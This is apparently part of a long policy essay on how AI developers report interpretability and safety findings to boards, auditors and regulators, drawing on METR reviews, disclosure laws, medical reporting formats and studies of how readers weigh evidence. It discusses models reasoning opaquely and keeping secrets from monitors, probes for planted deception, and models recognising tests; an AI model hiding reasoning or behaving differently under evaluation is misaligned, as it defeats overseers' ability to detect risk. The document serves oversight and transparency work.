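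This is the most direct public guidance on how much weight Anthropic's internal findings deserve. A reader should treat them as support for other evidence and be suspicious of any safety argument that would fail without them. The statement gives an overall judgement but no error rate, and it appeared on a research team's website, where few board members will look. Anthropic could repeat it in system cards, next to the findings it qualifies.

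The other evidence, however, is getting weaker. Anthropic's February risk report had an appendix on its models' "limited opaque reasoning capabilities", meaning their limited ability to reason without writing it down. By December, Lindsey had reported, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An argument that relied on reading a model's reasoning in February therefore needs new support, and the internal tools can't yet provide most of it.

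Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examines opaque reasoning alongside the ability to keep secrets. Readers should consider these together, because they can learn less from the transcripts of a model that is better at both. The developer then needs to tell them more about the reliability of whatever it uses instead of transcripts.

Readers may also have to wait for technical details. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and the first version of its sabotage risk report for that model is dated February 11, 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the paper introducing the method and the checks on its findings on May 7, after METR had finished reviewing the risk report.

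### What METR concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents since 2025. It has often agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but has become more critical of Anthropic's argument.

In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists seven categories of public evidence, and interpretability is not one of them.

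In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though it wanted more analysis in places (METR, 2026). METR could judge this better than an ordinary reader because, by its own later account, it had five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

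In May, METR (2026) was harsher about a different part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

The October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is the most relevant to interpretability because it covers misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

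That last doubt concerns the detection rate, so it weakens the reassuring result no matter how carefully Anthropic worded it. If the low rating depends on the model's limited capabilities, it may not hold for the next model. METR does not appear to have based its agreement on internal findings, so Anthropic can't cite it as outside support for them.

A board summary could easily leave this out. "METR agrees that the risk is low" is true, but a director who reads only that sentence would probably assume that METR also accepted the reasoning. The developer should report the reviewer's verdicts on the conclusion and on the argument on separate lines.

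In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research and assessed the level of risk separately from whether the models had crossed a warning threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

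### Who decides what a reviewer can publish

A reviewer who sees confidential evidence usually has to let the developer check the review before publication. The developer may have the right to redact specific information or to veto the review entirely. Readers can learn from a redaction statement whether the developer used these rights and whether the reviewer's conclusions depend on anything missing.

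A developer's veto can mislead readers even when every published review is accurate, because readers can't see the blocked reviews. Anthropic had a veto over the October review but let a critical verdict through without redactions, which is some evidence that it did not use the veto to protect its reputation. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions. The review was also limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

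METR had far more access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

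OpenAI has agreed to different terms with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi describes the terms for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against the company. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

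| Document | What the developer could withhold | What readers learn about the gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Any part of the review, or all of it | Anthropic withheld nothing |
| METR on research speed, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing, and a table describes the important gaps |
| Apollo's planned reports on OpenAI, in thezvi's account | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

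A redaction statement can also reassure readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can treat the published evidence as more or less what METR relied on.

OpenAI's agreements may also give outsiders more internal evidence. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse models' internals, mainly for monitoring and debugging training. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

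### Should developers publish the evidence?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a standardised claim and a settled way to test it, and the science of whether AI systems might escape human control has neither. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that developers should publish the evidence about risk, because nobody can develop proper standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

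This argument applies well to interpretability, because researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness, when a probe can be said to detect deception, and how much weight to give a search that finds nothing. A private reviewer may judge these questions sensibly, but other researchers can't learn from that judgement or correct it without seeing the evidence.

Developers have two main reasons for secrecy. Anthropic (2025) withheld text from its pilot risk report that would increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text where it saw too little public benefit in publishing. METR and an internal review team saw the unredacted report and could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave similar reasons for the heavier redactions in November 2026. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but feared giving other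 developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Publishing evidence about training methods could worsen the risk METR was measuring, so developers have a serious reason to withhold it. They have a much weaker reason to withhold a probe's detection rate, and should therefore have to justify each kind of redaction separately.

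The October review also shows that secrecy can make readers too confident. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was free to say so, which helped correct that impression, but readers still have to take its word for how much weaker the monitoring was.

Developers can publish more than they usually do. Anthropic released a transcript from one of its cybersecurity incidents so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders can use the transcript to check Anthropic's account of what Mythos 5 wrote and did, but they can't recompute the descriptions of the model's activations without the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly make up for this by releasing training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. Researchers can use those to test the method, but testing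 Anthropic's findings about Claude still requires an auditor with access to the model.

### What the law requires

Laws now oblige large developers to report on safety, but none of the main ones sets a format for interpretability findings.

| Law or code | What developers must provide |
| --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A model report for the EU's AI Office, with the developer's evaluations and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable |
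| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, a public report with each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public safety framework and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Requirements similar to California's and New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

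Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code comes closest to requiring what a calibrated report needs, because signatories must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For a developer that relied on a search of its model's internals, one such condition could be a new model whose reasoning is better hidden. Most of this information goes to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

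SB 53 does not mention interpretability. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This makes an omission that leaves readers too confident harder to punish than a lie. The fictional developer, for example, would probably be safe if it published its claim that it "found nothing worrying", since the team believed the claim and did competent work.

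SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This requirement resembles the redaction statements that METR negotiated for itself. thezvi's *AI #148* calls the RAISE Act New York's own version of SB 53.

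Illinois's audits could make more difference to interpretability claims than the other duties, because an auditor can ask for thresholds and failed attempts that a developer would not publish. But Cotra's objection applies here too. Without an agreed standard for a null finding, for example, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same search supports the developer's claim.

The law often does not require the detailed documents. Anthropic keeps a "frontier compliance framework" in addition to its own safety policy. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally, where much of the risk arises. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Anthropic made its risk reports less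 detailed, the law might do little to stop it.

Legislators have sometimes received worse information than readers of system cards. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote to Congress that a configuration error explained them better than misaligned goals did. It later withdrew that account, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Representative Greg Casar then complained that Anthropic had not fully answered a list of questions. According to his office, these included which models and tests the company's review of 141,006 runs covered, and what the models' reasoning traces showed. To test a claim about a model's goals, a legislator would also need to ask whether any internal findings supported it and how reliable the method was.

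### What boards see

Anthropic's current safety policy gives its board a role in decisions about major capability advances, along with senior executives and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also plans to issue a risk report every three to six months, with its evidence, threat models and safeguards. The directors may well receive an unredacted version, but Anthropic has not published what it gives them.

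The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board governs safety practices across OpenAI. One of its members, Paul Christiano, helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and could assess an ablation result without help, which most company directors could not do. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that nobody can yet rely on any of the available fixes for models that cheat and lie, but he speaks only for himself and does not describe what the committee receives.

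No developer appears to have published a board briefing that contains an interpretability finding, so outsiders can't tell whether directors see the failed searches and error rates, a one-line summary like the fictional developer's, or only the final risk rating.

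## What should a standard one-page summary contain?

The fictional developer told its board too little in a single sentence, but few directors will read a 186-page risk report. Readers in medicine and biology also depend on evidence they can't check themselves. Researchers in those fields developed standard formats that make missing facts easy to notice, and AI researchers have begun to do the same.

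### Formats from medicine and biology

A systematic review combines the results of all the studies on a medical question. Many reviews include a "summary of findings" table based on GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence. Each row lists one outcome, the size of the effect, and a certainty rating of high, moderate, low or very low. In *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, "high" means the reviewers are very confident the true effect is close to their estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different.

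Reviewers follow rules when they assign these ratings. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of breastfeeding and neurodevelopmental outcomes*, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The reviewers lower a rating by one or two levels if the studies have flaws, conflict with each other, address the question only indirectly or give imprecise estimates, or if unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished. They can raise it for a large effect. *Protocol*, the plan for a review of the COVID-19 drug remdesivir, also requires two reviewers to rate the evidence independently and give their reasons in the table.

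Each claim needs its own row because one document often makes claims of very different strength. *Outcomes of Iso-Elastic Acetabular Cup in Primary Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review of a hip implant, gives a high rating to its finding, from 11 studies, that under 1% of implants needed further surgery because they came loose. Its finding that the implant helps preserve bone comes from one trial and gets a low rating. The fictional developer's sentence also needs two rows, one for its claim about a circuit and one for its claim about deception.

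STARD, a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, is a closer match for probes because a probe is a kind of diagnostic test. It requires authors to compare the test's results with the patients' true condition, give the threshold for a positive result, and state whether they chose it in advance. Authors must also report how severe the disease was in the patients they tested, because a scan that finds only large tumours can score well when most patients have advanced cancer. A lie-detection probe can likewise score well when it is tested only on crude lies.

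MIAME, published in 2001, covers experiments that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. It requires researchers to report their raw data, how they processed it, and their final results, so that other scientists can repeat the analysis. This level of detail is about right for an auditor but far too much for a board. Lan and colleagues cite both MIAME and GRADE as precedents for interpretability.

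### Formats for AI evaluations

The best-known format in AI is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. Today's system cards developed from it. Developers have widely adopted the idea, but they still differ in how much they disclose about their safety tests.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a stricter standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and settled on 28 criteria. Several would also suit interpretability findings:

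- Developers state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance.
- They report results under other test conditions, or state that they didn't try any.
- They describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean, or state that there was none.
- They put everything in one document, since readers may not look up a missing figure elsewhere.
- If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they share it with an independent body and print a statement from that body.

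STREAM can't be used unchanged to report findings about a model's internals. It has no field for coverage, for instance, and it uses "ablation" to mean changing the test conditions, such as which tools a model can use, rather than disabling parts of the model.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria the researchers scored, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included stating what would have changed the conclusion.

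A summary should state the exact method, because a different method can give a different result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. The test's designers later ran a harder version, in which models had to pick all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A board that saw only the first result would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

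More recent work extends these formats. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common record for an evaluation that combines details of the benchmark, the model and the test run. It draws on a review of 52 studies with recommendations on AI evaluation and shows where they disagree. The Canadian government guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) advises evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose and the context it is meant to inform. For the fictional developer, that context is the board's decision about the release.

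### Proposals for interpretability

Lan and colleagues list common mistakes in interpretability research, with a check for each. For instance, if researchers might have picked favourable examples, the auditor checks whether they tested random ones and reported the failures. If they rely on a probe, the auditor looks for an experiment that changes the activations. Lan and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if the main evidence is people's subjective ratings, or if disturbing parts outside a circuit changes the model's behaviour about as much as disturbing the circuit does.

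Barez and colleagues want researchers to report five things about every method:

1. whether the importance it assigns to components matches what happens when researchers intervene on them
2. how much of the behaviour it accounts for
3. whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrases
4. whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
5. whether the explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors

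They tell researchers to report all five, not only the favourable ones. They also accept that this takes a lot of resources, that other metrics may suit some cases better, and that any pass mark may be arbitrary. The fifth item requires experiments with people, so most developers couldn't complete it before a release.

Other proposals come closer to grading a claim. Readers can use Joshi and colleagues' three levels of causal claim to check whether the wording is stronger than the method supports. Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes three stages of testing. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on models they haven't examined. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls, and check whether a stronger intervention has a larger effect. Finally, they test the claim on unfamiliar data. A developer could report how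 many of these stages a finding has passed.

None of these schemes does quite what GRADE does. Medical researchers broadly agree that a randomised trial is better evidence than an observational study, and GRADE's starting points depend on that agreement. Interpretability researchers have no agreed ranking of methods, so an overall grade would look more authoritative than it is.

### The completed summary

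The summary below combines these formats. It has eleven fields, a column for each claim and no overall grade. No developer has adopted it.

| Field | The circuit | The search for deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | 40 attention heads help the model give the true answer when a user suggests a wrong one | A search found no sign that the model deceives users in customer-service conversations |
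| Model version | The weights intended for release | The weights intended for release |
| Method | Ablation of attention heads | A probe and 30,000 SAE features, all from one layer |
| Coverage | The heads alone reproduce 56% or 87.5% of the preference for the true answer, depending on the replacement activations | One layer and 300 real conversations; nobody measured how many kinds of lie the features cover |
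| Ablation result and control | Ablating the heads cuts the preference by 75%; ablating 40 random heads cuts it by 5% | None, because the search found nothing to ablate |
| Uncertainty | 400 questions; nobody tested whether a new set would give the same heads | In a trial, the search caught 12 of 20 models with planted deception (60%, interval 39–78%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 others |
| Searched without result | Nobody looked for other heads that could do the same job | The probe and the features flagged nothing |
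| Registered plan | No; this was exploratory work | Yes |
| Matching behavioural result | True answers to 388 of the 400 questions | No false reports in 200 simulated conversations, but the model may have recognised 30 of them as tests |
| What would change the conclusion | Ablating the heads does as much damage when the user suggests nothing | Eight probe alarms, one confirmed case of deception, or false reports in more realistic tests |
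| Who checked it | Nobody outside the team | An auditor held the plan and picked the conversations, but did not rerun the search |

The gaps in the circuit column are as useful as the numbers. A director who doesn't know what an attention head is can still see that nobody has checked the finding, that the team didn't plan the analysis in advance, and that the heads may have nothing specific to do with honesty. The original sentence put the circuit claim first and worded it most confidently, though it is the weaker of the two claims.

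With these entries, the developer could replace its original sentence with this:

> "Our search for deception flagged nothing, but it also missed 8 of 20 models that we had trained to deceive, so this result should only roughly halve your estimate of the risk. The model may have recognised some of the behavioural tests it passed as tests, and we recommend repeating them in a more realistic form before you decide. We also found 40 attention heads that help the model answer correctly when a user suggests a wrong answer, but these heads may only retrieve facts."

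"Roughly halve" follows from the search's detection and false alarm rates if the board's initial estimate is fairly low and the search doesn't merely repeat what the behavioural test showed.

### What an auditor needs in addition

A board can stop at the page, but an auditor needs the material behind five of the fields:

| Field | Additional material |
| --- | --- |
| Method | The probe's training prompts and alarm threshold, the metric for each test, the code and the random seeds |
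| Ablation result and control | The score on every question, for both kinds of replacement activations and for each set of random heads |
| Uncertainty | The result for each of the 40 test models, with a description of how the team planted the deception |
| Searched without result | A list of every search, including any that the team abandoned |
| Registered plan | The plan itself and a dated log of changes |

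An auditor could use this material to notice a problem that isn't apparent from the summary. At the probe's threshold, even 300 honest conversations should have set off about three alarms, but the customer-service conversations set off none. That may have been luck, since it would happen about 5% of the time. But the probe may also score customer-service conversations lower than those the team used to set the threshold, in which case it could also miss more lies in them.

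### Can a form make weak evidence look strong?

A study can satisfy every item on a checklist except one and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary audit of research on a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors confirm that the data are suitable and the comparisons fair, and they reproduce the main results. But the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent", which can rise because unrelated words become less likely, even if the model doesn't favour "urgent" over "non-urgent" any more than before. When the auditors compare the two labels directly, several of the supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect, so the central claim fails.

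Lan and colleagues conclude that passing a checklist should count as one piece of evidence among many. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer can meet the standard with a badly flawed test, provided it discloses enough for readers to see the flaws, so nobody should use a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe. A busy reader could easily mistake a high score for a good safety result, so it's safer to leave the total off the page.

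A single grade can also hide disagreement. The hip review gave its highest rating to two findings from a mixture of observational studies and trials. The breastfeeding review rated the two kinds of study separately and started the observational ones at "low". Both reviews used GRADE, but "high" may not mean the same thing in each. STREAM has the same weakness despite its detailed scoring guide. Reed and colleagues found that scoring required subjective judgement, and they settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote.

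The developer can deal with this by reporting the disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which three of a safety team's eight core members dispute its risk assessment, each for a different reason. A board would learn more from those three reasons than from the word "moderate". The reasons belong under "who checked it" in the one-page summary.

Forms can also go out of date. A form designed around SAEs in 2024 would have had no place for the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic introduced in 2026. Lan and colleagues reply that specific tools get replaced, but general approaches such as replacing activations and looking for circuits tend to last, much as good programming habits outlast particular software. They want guidelines to set only minimal requirements, justify each one with evidence, and stay open to revision at any time. They answer the objection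 that it is too early for standards by arguing that early drafts would show where researchers disagree, and that the field will be harder to organise later. They add that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

This is a good argument for starting now with a short form, but minimal requirements have a drawback. The summary's coverage field works for almost any method because it doesn't name a metric. That also lets the developer report 98%, 90% or 15% for the same SAE, since each figure is true under a different metric. One solution is to keep the eleven fields fixed and publish a separate guide that lists the acceptable metrics for each method. Researchers could then revise the guide often and still compare old summaries with new ones. Lin and Liu have already written separate templates for four kinds of method, each listing the assumptions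 that authors should disclose.

Finally, a developer could fill in the form selectively. Compulsory fields make it harder to leave out an unfavourable number, especially if the developer has to write "not measured" instead of leaving a blank. But the developer could still complete a page for its best finding and none for the others. Medical reviewers reduce this problem by committing to outcomes before they start, and the remdesivir plan specifies a table that includes every outcome in the review. The fictional developer could likewise list in its registered plan every claim that will get a column, and the auditor could refuse to sign a summary with a column missing.

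The auditor would still depend on the developer for the list of searches. Under a similar rule in GRADE, reviewers lower their rating when they suspect that unfavourable studies went unpublished. An auditor who can't confirm that the list is complete should say so on the page, and the board should then give the reassuring result less weight.

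## Do readers judge better when findings are reported this way?

The fictional developer's one-page summary gives its board far more information than the original sentence did, but the directors may still judge the model no more accurately. For instance, they might be so impressed that the team looked inside the model that they skip the row about missed cases. No published experiment appears to have tested such a summary on directors, auditors or regulators. For almost two decades, though, psychologists have studied how people react to explanations and to stated uncertainty.

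### Do mechanistic explanations persuade beyond their evidence?

Neuroscience, which explains behaviour by what happens in the brain, is the closest parallel to interpretability that psychologists have tested. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people prefer an explanation that mentions the brain, even if the mention adds nothing. It used 18 findings from psychology, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Good explanations gave a reason, in this case that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who knows less, while bad ones only restated the finding. A second version of each explanation added that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe.

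Participants rated the explanations from −3 to +3. The 81 people with no training in neuroscience gave these average ratings:

| | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

Adding an irrelevant sentence about brain scans barely affected ratings of good explanations but made bad ones seem slightly satisfying. It also swayed 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not make bad explanations more satisfying to 48 neuroscience experts, who rated good explanations lower when the sentence was included.

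The effect has mostly held up, though it is modest. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports five repeats of the test of bad explanations, with 797 people. Combined with the original result, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (0.23–0.57). *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect again in a preregistered study of 430 people, mainly among those with less expertise. It also cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect that was weaker on jury verdicts than on ratings of how satisfying an explanation was. A paragraph about circuits may therefore do more to make directors feel they understand a model than to change how they vote.

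Pictures seem to matter much less than text. A 2008 study reported that people agreed more with a news article when a brain image appeared beside it. Michael and colleagues repeated the study ten times with 1,971 people. With the original data included, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (0.00–0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (Farah and Hook, 2013) also found little support for the claim that brain images are unusually persuasive. However, the news article already described brain research, so the image may have had little to add.

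It is less clear whether the effect extends beyond neuroscience. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) added irrelevant details from a more fundamental science to explanations in six fields, for example hormones to an explanation of why lizards bob their heads. Their 259 participants rated explanations with these details slightly higher on average than those without (1.26 against 1.04, on the same scale from −3 to +3), although the effect reversed for social science. If people generally prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts, they would probably also be too easily impressed by explanations that cite features and attention heads. But in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce the effect in three preregistered experiments.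 *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records another failure. That replication also found no significant preference for good explanations over bad ones, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect the effect.

Interpretability researchers borrow words such as "neuron" and "circuit" from brain science. Nobody seems to have tested whether these words are also persuasive in interpretability reports.

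### When people can see how a model works

Experiments give little support to the claim that transparency helps users trust a model to the right degree, though *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, makes this claim.

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), asked 3,800 laypeople to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, which in most of the experiments added $350,000 for each bathroom. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. The formula was a complete and accurate explanation, far better than anything researchers can offer for a language model, and people who saw a short version of it got better at predicting the model's output. But the model badly overpriced a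 one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed where the mistake came from.

Information overload seems to have been the cause. In a later experiment, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A board's directors could likewise write down how risky they think the model is before they open the summary, and the developer could put the most troubling entry at the top.

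Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, come closest to testing interpretability itself. They had 80 laypeople write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half also saw a chart of traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, calculated from the model's activations. Those who saw the chart later rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (*d*). They felt no better able to predict how the chatbot might misbehave.

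This experiment is weak evidence that a readout of activations raises trust without improving understanding, which would be alarming if true. The group that saw the chart was slightly more trusting beforehand, and its trust did not rise significantly more than the other group's (p = 0.437). Final trust was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance. The experiment did not test whether the trust was deserved.

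Judging that requires answers that are known to be right or wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them, with an AI's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and these are the results for four of them:

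| What people saw with the answer | Answers they accepted | Judgements that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57.3% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. People who saw the model's reasoning were right just as often as people who saw both sides. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest when they saw both sides (40.9%). Each group had about 100 wrong answers, so chance could account for much of this difference. The results still give some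 reason to print the case against a finding beside the case for it, as the summary does in its field for what would change the conclusion.

### Ranges and verbal hedges

Developers may fear that readers will dismiss a finding reported with a wide range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as how many people were unemployed in the UK. Some also read a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

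| | Number only | With a range | With a verbal hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seemed (out of 7) | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (out of 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |

Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly (*d* = −0.15), while the hedge lowered it much more (*d* = −0.55). The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number. Calling a figure "estimated" did not make it seem less certain. The researchers then tried a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust did not fall measurably.

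Other studies are less encouraging. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) cites an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) describes a set of earlier studies in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took them as a sign of the opposite.

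So a developer loses little trust by reporting honest ranges. But trust is the wrong measure for a calibrated report, because a reader should trust a detection rate less if it comes from 20 test models than if it comes from 2,000. Readers may not make this adjustment. In one of the four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some people and doubled it for others, and people found the number about equally uncertain whichever range they saw. They apparently noticed that there was a range but not how wide it was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A director may therefore react to "60% (39–78%)" much as they would to "60% (58–62%)". The developer can supply the missing context by saying what the range means for the decision, for example that the search might miss anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths of deceptive models.

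### Likelihood words

Risk reports, including Anthropic's, also express uncertainty with words such as "unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done this for years and gives each word an official meaning. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked members of the public what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. Their answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended and varied with their views on climate change. Printing the numerical range next to each probability word brought the answers closer to the official meanings and increased agreement between people, whatever their views. Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 in 24 countries and 17 languages. People misread the words even when they had the IPCC's conversion table,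 so a developer that defines its words in a separate section should also repeat the range wherever it uses them.

US intelligence agencies have a working scale of this kind. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets standards for their analysts, assigns a range to each expression:

| Expression | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
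| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates how likely something is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence. Analysts must not combine the two in one sentence, because readers easily confuse "low confidence" with "low probability". The fictional developer could follow this rule by writing, "It is very unlikely (5–20%) that the model deceives users. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we searched only one layer."

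The scale would need changes before developers could use it for safety claims. In the developer's earlier calculation, a model that passed the behavioural test but set off the internal alarm had a 26% chance of being deceptive. Under Directive 203, that is "unlikely". A director who heard that word might approve a release, but probably wouldn't after hearing "one in four". The scale also has no word for probabilities below 1%, where the difference between one in 200 and one in a million matters a great deal if the outcome is a catastrophe.

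### Do short summaries help?

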